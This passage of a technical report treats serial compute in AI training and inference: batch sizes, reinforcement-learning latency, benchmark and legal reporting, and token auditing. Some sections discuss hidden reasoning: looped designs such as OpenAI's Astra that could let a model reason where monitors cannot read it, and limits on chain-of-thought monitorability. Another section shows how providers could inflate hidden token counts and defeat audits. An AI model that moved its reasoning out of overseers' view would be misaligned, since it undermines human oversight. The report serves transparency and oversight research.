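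Below the critical batch size, the number of updates can change a lot with almost no effect on the model. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compares models trained on 10.4 billion tokens each, with batch sizes from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Larger batches reduced the number of updates from about 40,000 to 5,000, but the final loss (the error in predicting text) differed by no more than 0.004.

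Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during a training run. They took saved copies of the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models from different points in training, trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest size that did not noticeably raise the loss. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale, which developers had used as a substitute that takes less compute to measure, was too low by several orders of magnitude.

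Merrill and colleagues then trained the smaller model again, starting with a small batch and doubling it twice. It reached a slightly better loss than the original with 43 per cent fewer updates. The change affected how the software grouped the tokens, so it would not appear in a FLOP count. However, the test on each saved copy covered only 2 billion tokens, compared with about 600 billion in a full run, and a batch that looks harmless in the test could still do damage later.

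The 2018 formula is less reliable for small batches. It implies that a batch of one example uses the least data, but Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, notes that in practice the best batch grows with the amount of text. He fitted a law with separate terms for batch size and updates:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

Here N is the number of parameters, M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of updates, and the other letters are fitted constants. The number of training tokens is M × K, so for a given model the FLOP count determines only the product of M and K. The loss also depends on how the developer divides that product between batch size and number of updates.

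Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, arguing that the formula fails for a common way of training, in which the learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) stays constant for most of the run. In their experiments, small batches needed less data than large ones to reach a high loss, but more to reach a low one. Their use of one learning rate for batches from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens weakens this evidence, because a rate that suits a large batch can be too high for a small one, whose gradients are noisier. Bergsma and colleagues adjusted another training setting for each batch size and found that the formula fitted well except at very small batches.

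None of this gives a dependable batch size for a run of 10 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues' law, as *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) states it, would put the critical batch size at about 30 million tokens, but their runs used at most about 25 billion tokens. Schaipp's law gives a best batch size of about 15 million tokens, and an older law from DeepSeek gives about 76 million. The example's batch size of 16 million is plausible, but a developer would have to test it.

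Which model trains fastest also depends on how the chips share the work. Bergsma and colleagues first assumed that the time per update grows in proportion to model size. Under that assumption, small models trained on unusually large amounts of text trained quickly, because their updates are short and the extra text allows larger batches. When they assumed that every update takes equally long, large models trained on little text were the fastest. In practice, the effect of model size on update time falls between these two assumptions, because chips can divide up a matrix multiplication but have to go through the layers in order.

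### How communication delays limit the largest runs

However many chips a developer has, an update takes at least as long as one forward and one backward pass. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, used this to estimate the largest possible run of a given length. Their simplified model has two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, so L layers require 4L of them in sequence. Each takes at least t seconds, because a chip needs time to start the calculation and to exchange results with other chips. For D tokens and a batch of B tokens:

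shortest training time = 4Lt × D/B

In one estimate, which assumes 100 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds, the shortest possible update takes 3.6 milliseconds. Three months then allow about 2.2 billion updates, or 8.6 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, the model would have about 4 × 10^14 parameters and the run would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Under these assumptions, a larger run would not fit into three months even with more chips.

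The limit is proportional to the square of B/(Lt), because a longer permitted chain allows both more text and a larger model. Doubling the batch or halving the number of layers would quadruple the limit. The limit would be about 4 × 10^32 FLOP with a batch of 17 million tokens, where the OLMo measurements levelled off.

Chips would start to stand idle much sooner, because they also need time to move large amounts of data. For three-month runs on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that utilisation starts to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The estimate depends heavily on their assumption that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. With an exponent of about a third, which DeepSeek had reported, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The square-root law for text implies an exponent of a quarter when the model and the text grow together, so the threshold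 probably lies between these two figures. If the critical batch size stops growing, as in the OLMo runs, the threshold would be lower than the square-root law suggests.

Current runs are far below the limit on sequential steps. At 3.6 milliseconds each, the 2.5 million updates in the example would take two and a half hours, while the run takes 23 days on 10,000 chips. Total compute and the number of chips therefore determine how long such a run takes, and FLOP is a good guide to its chip time. The limit of 2 × 10^31 FLOP is more than three million times the example run's compute.

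### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate the answers it learns from. A simple system waits until every answer in the batch is complete, scores them all and then updates the parameters. The critical path of each update therefore includes all the serial steps needed to generate the longest answer in its batch.

Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model goes through 1,000 such updates. Each update uses 1,000 answers, which average 20,000 tokens, and the longest answer in each has 64,000. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so the total is about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.3 per cent of the compute for the original training. But the critical path contains 64 million forward passes, compared with 2.5 million forward and 2.5 million backward passes in the original training. At 100 tokens per second, the writing alone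 takes over seven days, however many chips are available.

According to *DORA* (2026), writing the answers takes 50 to 80 per cent of the time in each reinforcement learning step. Much of the hardware can stand idle during this time because a few very long answers delay the rest. *DARTS* (2026) describes several remedies. The system can start more prompts than it needs and postpone the slowest ones to a later batch, or it can interrupt long answers and resume them after the update. A fully asynchronous system keeps writing answers while it trains on earlier ones.

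Asynchronous training shortens the critical path because an update no longer needs answers from the latest version of the model. If the answers may come from a version four updates old, writing one answer can overlap with five updates. In the example, the average wait per update could fall from 640 seconds to 128. However, the model then learns from answers its current version might not give, which can make training unstable or the resulting model worse.

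The delay that training can tolerate seems to depend on the method. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept training stable for 6,000 updates at a lag of four with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and for 1,450 updates at a lag of eight with a 30-billion-parameter model. Training got worse or collapsed when they replaced parts of their method with common alternatives.

In July 2026, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still described most large-scale systems as synchronous. By September, DeepSeek was using asynchronous training for nearly all its reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its system pauses unfinished answers whenever it has enough complete ones to train on, so a later version of the model may finish an answer that an earlier one began. Multiplying the number of updates by the longest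 answer's length would overstate the length of the critical path in such a run.

Larger batches can also save time, though far less than the fall in updates suggests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics problems until it scored about 77 per cent on two years of the AIME. They used the same hardware each time and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size:

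| Answers per update | Updates | Answers in total | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Cutting the number of updates from 120 to 15 shortened the run by only 29 per cent. Generating more answers at once uses the chips more efficiently, but the time for each update grows with the number of tokens. Doubling the smallest batch in the table multiplied the time to collect answers by 1.53 and the time to update the parameters by 2.06.

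Above 8,192 answers per update, the model needed 1.6 times as many answers, and the run with six updates took longer than the one with 120. The true increases may be somewhat smaller, because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals, and the runs with the two largest batches had already passed the target when tested.

### Figures that describe a training run

A useful description of a training run gives the FLOP, the number of updates, the batch size, the duration in days, and the number and type of chips. The FLOP measures the total arithmetic, and the number of updates measures the length of the serial chain. Multiplying the number of updates by the batch size gives the number of tokens, which a reader can check against the FLOP if the developer also states the number of active parameters. If the batch size grew during training, the developer should give the schedule, because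 multiplying by the final size would overstate the number of tokens.

Multiplying the number of days by the number of chips gives the chip time, and comparing that with the total FLOP shows how fully the run used its hardware. The number of days alone is weak evidence of how many serial steps the run took. In the first example, 10,000 chips would take 23 days with either batch size, although one run has four times as many updates. The number of layers also helps in estimating the serial steps, because each update passes forward and then backward through every layer.

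For reinforcement learning, developers should report the batch size in both answers and tokens, the average and maximum answer lengths, and the largest lag allowed between generating an answer and training on it. They should report these figures separately from those for the original training. In the examples, reinforcement learning adds less than 0.3 per cent to the FLOP of the original training but has by far the longer critical path, which combined figures would hide.

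## What developers, benchmarks and laws report now

In late 2026, prices, speeds and token counts for AI models are easy to find. Developers occasionally disclose something about training compute, and several laws count it. Few published figures measure serial compute directly, but readers can estimate it from some of the others.

### The fields Artificial Analysis publishes

Artificial Analysis tests models through the interfaces that customers use and combines the results into a score called the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks a quarter of the weight each. Its model pages, such as *Claude Fable 5*, include minutes per task, cost per task, output tokens per second and the time to the first token of the final answer. For that model's successor, Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis also lists 110 million output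 tokens for the whole index.

Output tokens are the closest of these fields to serial compute, but only for a model that writes a single chain per task. If a service runs several threads internally and reports their combined tokens, users can't tell how long the longest thread was.

Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* defines output speed as the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens, divided by the full duration of the request. This figure can't distinguish parallel from serial generation, so a service with ten threads writing 50 tokens per second each could look the same as one that writes 500 tokens per second in a single chain. For agents, the calculation excludes the time that tools take to run, so a slow website doesn't make the model look slow.

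Artificial Analysis defines output speed differently in its separate load test for hardware, where it starts the clock at the first token. If a 1,000-token answer begins after two seconds and then arrives at 100 tokens per second, its output speed is 100 tokens per second by the hardware definition and 83 by the other, which includes the two-second wait.

The load test supplies the information about load that most latency figures lack. It sends queries of 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, first one at a time, then 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64 at once, and then in steps of 64 until throughput stops rising. At each level it records the total throughput and the median time per query, which shows how much longer each user waits as load increases.

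### MLPerf, agent leaderboards and ARC Prize

MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark, compares chips and servers by running the same model on each. Its main result for language models is throughput. In its server test, a system has to keep 99 per cent of requests within limits on the time to first token and the time per token. For Llama 2 70B, an older test model, those limits were 2 seconds and 200 milliseconds. The test checks only whether latency is within the limits, so 50 and 190 milliseconds per token both pass.

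The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, maintained by researchers at Princeton, lists an agent's accuracy alongside the dollar cost of the run. METR's time horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person eight hours.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, usually plots scores against cost per task. Its announcement of results for a preview of OpenAI's o3, in December 2024, gave much more than that. The model attempted 100 puzzles in two configurations:

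| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per sample, by division | 55,000 | 55,700 |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |

The second configuration used about 173 times as many tokens because it made more attempts at each puzzle, while the average chain stayed the same length. The total alone would have suggested that the model thought far harder about each puzzle. Readers need the number of samples to tell the difference, and few announcements include it.

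The times are harder to interpret. Writing 55,000 tokens in 1.3 minutes requires about 700 tokens per second, which would have been extremely fast for a large reasoning model in 2024. The time may have been an average over puzzles that ran at once, or each sample may have included parallel work. In the second case, the critical path would be shorter than 55,000 tokens.

### How the ranking changes with the field

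A comparison of two Anthropic models, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, has a different winner depending on the field. The effort setting is in brackets:

| Field | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest index score | 53 (max) | 51 (max) |
| Highest output speed, tokens per second | 66 (max) | 57 (medium) |
| Lowest cost per task | $2.37 (low) | $1.10 (low) |

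Fable 5.1 leads on score and speed, and Opus 5 leads on cost. But each row uses the best setting for the measure it reports, so Opus 5's score of 51 and its cost of $1.10 come from different settings.

In a 1 September post, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared settings with similar scores. Fable 5.1 scored 65 at its second-highest setting and cost $2.72 per task, while Opus 5 scored 63 at its highest and cost $2.34. Which model is better value can also depend on the effort setting. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5 outperformed the older Fable 5 at a lower cost, but at low effort it was slightly worse value than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

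Scores from different dates don't belong in one table. Opus 5 scored 61 at its launch, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, then 63 in September and 51 on the comparison page. Presumably the model stayed the same and the tests or their weighting changed.

Price can also hide a change in computation. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task, 20 per cent more than Fable 5's roughly $3.13, but it wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Anthropic had cut the price of reading cached input by three-quarters, which saved about $1.40 per task. Without that cut, Fable 5.1 would have cost about $5.16 per task, 65 per cent more than Fable 5. The 20 per cent rise in cost was therefore much smaller than the rise in tokens written, and probably much smaller than the rise in sequential passes.

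On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Opus 5 did better at high effort than at maximum effort. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* explains that each attempt took longer at the maximum setting, which left time for fewer attempts within the time limit. The testing firm Vals.ai found that the highest settings also tended to produce more complicated solutions with more errors, so the time limit may not be the whole explanation. If it is, faster chips could reverse the order without any change to the model or its chains of thought.

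### What developers publish with a model

Most figures published with a new model cover price, speed and maximum length. For Opus 5, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 52.8 output tokens per second, up to 128,000 tokens of output and five effort levels.

The output limit is a rough measure of serial compute. It limits the chain of tokens in a single response to 128,000, which would take about 40 minutes to write at the standard speed, but an agent can make many calls in a row. The effort levels are less informative because "high" and "max" don't correspond to a stated number of tokens. Opus 5 at "high" may not write as much as another model at "high", including its own successor.

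Customers can measure the average from their bills, as the AI company Nous Research did in mid-2025. Its study *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compares the number of characters each model showed with the number of tokens billed. Open models showed 3 to 3.4 characters per token, about the same as ordinary text. OpenAI's models and some of Anthropic's showed about 0.3, because they displayed only a summary of their reasoning.

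The separate counts of reasoning tokens were often unreliable. For some Claude models, the count covered only the rewritten reasoning, and other services reported more reasoning tokens than total tokens. Nous Research therefore relied on the billed total, which includes the reasoning and the answer. For a single chain, this total is also the better estimate of serial compute.

The comparison found that on a school competition problem about apple trees, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,104 reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-120b averaged 268. Both models reached the right answer in the examples shown. Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, so a low price per token did not always mean a low price per answer. The comparison covered 2025 models and a small set of questions. Billing records remain a practical way to compare newer models, as long as the customer knows whether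 the service runs threads in parallel.

### OpenAI's statement about Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model was a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Safety researchers worried that this would let the model do more of its reasoning where nobody could read it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered on the social network X that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", as quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* He also said that OpenAI would share more about the design later, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*.

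Some coverage confused looping with hiding the chain of thought. Kahn's article describes the final answer as a looped model's only readable output. Raschka, who writes explanations of model designs, objects that reusing layers adds computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would, and doesn't suppress the written reasoning. Raschka's account fits Pachocki's statement better, since a factor of two in depth would mean little if Astra wrote nothing until it had finished.

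The statement rules out a very large increase in the depth of one pass. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4 has 100 layers, and that Astra has 20 layers that run once and a block of 40 that repeats. Four loops would give Astra 180 layers in sequence, which is within the factor of two, but five would give 220 and exceed it. The 32 loops that Geiping and colleagues used would give 1,300. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses at three or four loops, assuming that the model would be somewhat shallower than GPT-4 without them. That guess is reasonable, but a smaller block could run many more times within the same limit.

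Nobody outside OpenAI can turn the ratio into a number of operations, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Pachocki didn't give a counting rule either, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. The same article cites an estimate by Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and it reads up to 2,048 tokens. Redwood Research's formula gives

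96 × (4 × 14 + 11 + 17) = 8,064

which is 20 times as many. Roger's figure is close to four operations per layer, so it probably treats a whole matrix multiplication as one step. Roger proposed 100,000 serial operations without readable text as the point at which a model no longer reasons mainly in words. By the smaller count, GPT-3 would reach that point after 250 loops, and by Redwood's formula after about 12.

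As with the Gemma models, a ratio should be less sensitive to the rule if OpenAI applied the same rule to both models. But if Astra's loops share a cache, an unreadable chain could run through many tokens, and a figure for one pass would miss it. Pachocki's statement doesn't cover this possibility.

The number of loops may also be adjustable. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that the statement would be true of a model with a "dial" set to a low depth that OpenAI could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could deploy Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the design made it natural to add many more loops to future models. The statement refers to "present" frontier models, so it leaves both possibilities open.

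Published experiments give mixed results on how far the number of loops can be raised after training. Geiping and colleagues' model could use 64 loops after training with up to 32, but other models became unpredictable beyond the number used in training. Among larger models, Ouro uses four loops and Loopie, with 20 billion parameters, uses two. The article took this survey from an AI model's summary of papers that its author had mostly not read, so it still needs checking. Raschka's example also favors a small number of loops. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model, found that running its layers twice gave the best trade-off, and that further passes barely helped and made training much slower.

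Nanbeige's developers also published what OpenAI withheld. Their model has 22 layers and runs them twice, so readers can work out that each token passes through 44 layers in sequence and apply whichever counting rule they prefer. In a document separate from their paper on NLS depth, Sheffield and colleagues call on companies to say how much their designs allow hidden reasoning and communication.

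### Training loss and Kaplan's post

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measure of their training that almost no leading laboratory had disclosed before. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported OpenAI's perplexity figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of data from OpenAI's own code. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and its logarithm is the loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

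Loss measures what the first stage of training achieved, so it can fall because a developer used more compute or better methods. It doesn't indicate how many FLOP or updates the run took, or how deep the model is.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the exchange of data but argues against using loss alone to set limits on development, partly because it ignores the later stage of reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capabilities index:

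| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, and very different scores. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write long chains of thought before answering, while GPT-4o answers more or less directly. Part of the difference in score is probably serial compute at the time of answering, which no measure of pretraining can include. (The test settings also varied between models, so the exact gaps deserve some caution.)

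Kaplan's post also repeats Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outside estimates have typically been too high. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his conclusion that training compute is no longer enough to judge what a model can do. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The limit applies only to an unnamed majority of the models, so the largest ones may exceed it.

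One outside estimator, Vladimir Nesov, revised his figures in a reply to that post. He had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. His new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives:

old guess: 6 × (650 × 10^9)² × 120 ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

new guess: 6 × (450 × 10^9)² × 60 ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

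The parameter count fell by less than a third, but total compute fell by a factor of four, because the formula multiplies by the parameter count twice and the number of tokens per parameter also halved. Nesov's old guess assumed 8-bit arithmetic and the new one assumes 16-bit, but the disclosed FLOP figure doesn't include the precision.

Anthropic had corrected outsiders before. Willison (2025) reported in March 2025 that the company had told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Two corrections in the same direction suggest that outside estimates for closed models tend to be too high, at least for Anthropic. But Anthropic chooses when to comment, so its corrections are weak evidence about models on which it has stayed silent.

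### Legal thresholds and forms

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general models trained with more operations than that, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below it if the company counted operations as these laws do, but Anthropic could still have duties under both laws because of any larger model it has trained.

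The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which brings extra duties to assess and reduce serious risks. A model trained with Nesov's revised figure of 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed the EU threshold but not the American ones.

All three laws count total training compute. None has a threshold for the number of updates, the depth of the model or the computation it performs after release. A developer could let a model write chains of thought ten times as long, or run more loops per token, without bringing it closer to a threshold, unless the change required more training.

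Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers to record training time, along with compute, in their technical documentation. The Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, has entries for training time in both calendar days and chip days, training FLOP, the number of parameters, and the FLOP the model uses on an inference task that the developer describes. Developers supply the form to the authorities on request and don't have to publish it. California's law requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Neither California's law nor New York's requires them to report training time.

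None of these entries shows the length of the serial chain. The forms would be identical for the two 23-day runs compared earlier, which differ only in batch size and number of updates.

The table covers the main published fields, or for the EU form, the fields that regulators can request:

| Who reports | Total compute | Serial compute | Elapsed time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Output tokens | Only if the model writes a single chain | Minutes per task, tokens per second, time to first token | Cost per task |
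| MLPerf Inference | – | – | Throughput within latency limits | – |
| ARC Prize, for o3 in 2024 | Tokens and number of samples | Average tokens per sample, by division | Minutes per puzzle | Cost per task |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | – | – | – | Cost of the run |
| METR's time horizons | – | – | Human time only | – |
| Anthropic, for Opus 5 | – | Longest possible response | Tokens per second | Per million tokens |
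| OpenAI, for Astra | – | Depth relative to GPT-4 | Speed of service tiers | Per million tokens |
| Kaplan, for most 2026 Claude models | Upper limit on training FLOP | – | – | – |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Training FLOP, and inference FLOP on one task | – | Calendar days and chip days of training | – |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A threshold, with no figure to publish | – | – | – |

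## Obstacles to comparable reports and proposed remedies

Few companies report serial compute, and the figures that do exist are hard to compare. Some of the obstacles are technical, such as the choice of unit. The others arise because companies hide some of their models' work from customers and keep model designs secret from competitors.

### Tokens as a unit

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. In Nous Research's study of bills, open models averaged 3 to 3.4 characters per token. A chain of thought of 300,000 characters would take 100,000 tokens at 3 characters per token and about 88,000 at 3.4.

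The same text can have different token counts even under one tokenizer, because different sequences of tokens can spell the same words. A model might write "critical" as one token, or as "crit" followed by "ical". Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Inflation* that readers therefore can't tell from the visible text alone how many tokens the model generated.

Characters seem a more neutral unit than tokens, since customers can count them without knowing the tokenizer. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) recommend billing by character. They show that charging per token gives providers an incentive to overstate the number of tokens, and that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes it.

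For serial compute, though, characters would be a worse unit than tokens. A model normally runs one forward pass per token, so a tokenizer that fits more characters into each token reduces the number of sequential passes. The 100,000-token version of the text takes about 14 per cent more passes than the 88,000-token version, and a character count would hide this difference.

Passes also differ in length between models. Gemma 3 1B has an NLS depth of 1,954, while the deepest open models that Sheffield and colleagues examined have depths close to 17,000. By that measure, 1,000 tokens from one of the deepest models could have as long a critical path as 8,700 tokens from Gemma.

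The best available remedy is to report the number of tokens on the critical path and the depth per token separately. Their product is less useful because it doesn't show how many readable steps a monitor has. For example, a chain of 10,000 tokens at a depth of 2,000 and a chain of 1,000 tokens at a depth of 20,000 both come to 20 million serial operations, but the first gives a monitor ten times as many readable steps.

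### Hidden reasoning

Many services show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. According to Hoque and colleagues, this is because competitors could train their own models on the full text, attackers could use it to get around safety measures, and it might contain private information. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) also declines to recommend publishing internal chains of thought, because public attention could push developers to train models to write presentable thoughts instead of faithful ones.

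A bill for 20,000 reasoning tokens doesn't show whether the model wrote one long chain or the service ran ten shorter attempts and returned the best. The customer can't be sure the count is accurate either. Substituting a cheaper model may make the answers worse, but *IMMACULATE* (2026) notes that a false token count leaves no sign in the output. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls padding the count "token inflation" and describes a related problem, "call inflation", in the hidden calls that agent services make.

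Researchers have proposed several ways to check the reported number of hidden reasoning tokens. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider turns the reasoning into numerical fingerprints and commits to them in a hash tree, which lets an auditor verify the number of tokens by checking selected pieces. The auditor also tests whether the content is relevant to the answer. This method detected inflated counts up to 94.7 per cent of the time. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) needs no access to the reasoning. It trains a model to predict the number of hidden tokens from the question and answer, so that customers can spot bills that look too high. The prediction is difficult because the amount of reasoning varies with the subject and the style of the prompt.

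Hoque and colleagues tested both methods, along with a statistical test that requires the full reasoning text, and found that a dishonest provider could defeat all three. In the most permissive case, the provider could inflate the hidden count by 1,469 per cent on average without detection, turning a $100 bill into about $1,569. With the reasoning fully visible, it could still overstate the total by 51 per cent. The methods check things that usually accompany an honest count, such as relevance, and rely on evidence that the provider supplies. The study gives no evidence that any provider does this.

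Even a perfect count wouldn't distinguish system A from system B, since both would correctly report 64,000 tokens. With each answer, a provider could also return the number of tokens on the longest path and the number of chains. Neither number would reveal what the model wrote, but customers would have to trust both unless the provider could prove them.

### Proof from hardware and cryptography

Hoque and colleagues conclude that a reliable audit needs evidence the provider doesn't control. A secure area of a chip could count tokens and sign a receipt, which would verify the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the receipt would also have to show that the model generated those tokens while answering the question. Alternatively, the computation could be rerun by a third party, who would need access to the model and the customer's full conversation.

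*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a cryptographic alternative that keeps the model's weights and hidden reasoning secret. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights, hidden instructions and rules for choosing tokens without revealing them. After each answer, a separate program proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation match the commitment. The proof covers the hidden reasoning, and anyone with the customer's request and the visible answer can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

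Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds, but producing one took 450 seconds of GPU time for a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The guarantee is also loose, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the committed computation in every answer and still pass. Reducing that share to a tenth of the computation would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

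*TensorCommitments* (2026) uses a lower-overhead method that added only about 1 per cent to a ten-second run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The trade-off is that it doesn't prove the whole computation was correct.

Song's proofs show that a provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which chips produced it, so they can't confirm a claim such as "640 seconds on 16 H100s". Cryptography may eventually make token counts trustworthy, but someone with access to the installation will still have to measure elapsed time.

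### Where the system begins and ends

Suppose a coding agent writes 4,000 tokens in sequence. It also waits for a helper model to write 6,000, and for a failed call that the service abandons after 2,000 tokens and starts again. Software tests then take ten minutes, and a person takes an hour to approve the result. At 100 tokens per second, the figures depend on what the developer includes:

| What the report includes | Tokens on the longest path | Elapsed time |
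|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 4,000 | 40 seconds |
| + helper model | 10,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| + failed call | 12,000 | 2 minutes |
| + software tests | 12,000 | 12 minutes |
| + human approval | 12,000 | 1 hour 12 minutes |

All five rows accurately describe the same job. The failed call is the hardest to classify because it belongs in the waiting time, but if the second attempt started from scratch, the 2,000 lost tokens contributed nothing to the answer.

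Sheffield and colleagues measure depth only within the AI system, which they define to include an agent with stored memories and a group of agents that communicate with one another. The definition excludes people and the computers that a model uses through tools. It also excludes training between conversations, but includes any updates a model makes to its own weights while working on an answer.

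This boundary would also suit a token count, but some cases remain unclear. A web search falls outside the boundary because it is a tool. But if the search service uses its own language model to summarise the pages, that model could count as a helper, and the company running the agent may not know how many tokens the model generated.

A workable convention is to count tokens from every model whose output had to arrive before the answer could be produced, and to list the time spent on tools, people and failed calls separately. If an outside service doesn't disclose its token count, the report can note this and give the elapsed time in seconds.

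### Settings that change the figure

Most current models have several effort levels, and some designs may also let developers adjust the depth of a pass. An average can be misleading in such cases. For example, a looped model might have 20 layers that run once and a block of 40 that runs twice for 95 per cent of requests and eight times for the rest. Most passes would then have 100 layers in sequence, and some would have 340. A reader given only the average, 112, would not know that some passes are more than three times as deep as most.

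Sheffield and colleagues see value in reporting the largest depth in actual use, a rough distribution of depths, and the largest depth the model could easily reach while still performing well. The last would address Greenblatt's worry about a "dial".

Developers should also report how the number of tokens varies between requests. If nine requests in ten take 2,000 tokens and the tenth takes 64,000, the average is 8,200, which is not close to any of them. A median and a 95th percentile for each effort level would be far more informative. The developer would also have to name the set of tasks measured, since the length of reasoning depends heavily on the question.

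### What the figures reveal to competitors

Companies already disclose little about how they build their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, which presents a 2025 index of company disclosures, describes the entire industry as opaque about training compute. Depth and batch size are more sensitive because they reveal design choices.

Suppose a developer announced that its model had an NLS depth of exactly 7,120 on a text of 64,000 tokens. A competitor who assumed a standard transformer with a width of 10,000 could use Redwood Research's formula to work out the number of layers:

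7,120 / (4 × 14 + 16 + 17) = 80

Rounding removes much of this information. A figure of "about 3.5 times the depth of Gemma 3 1B", rounded to the nearest half, covers depths from roughly 6,400 to 7,400. If the competitor knew only that the width was between about 4,000 and 33,000, the model could have from 70 to 87 layers. A less conventional design would be even harder to reconstruct. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's gives a competitor even less information, since it allows a fourfold range.

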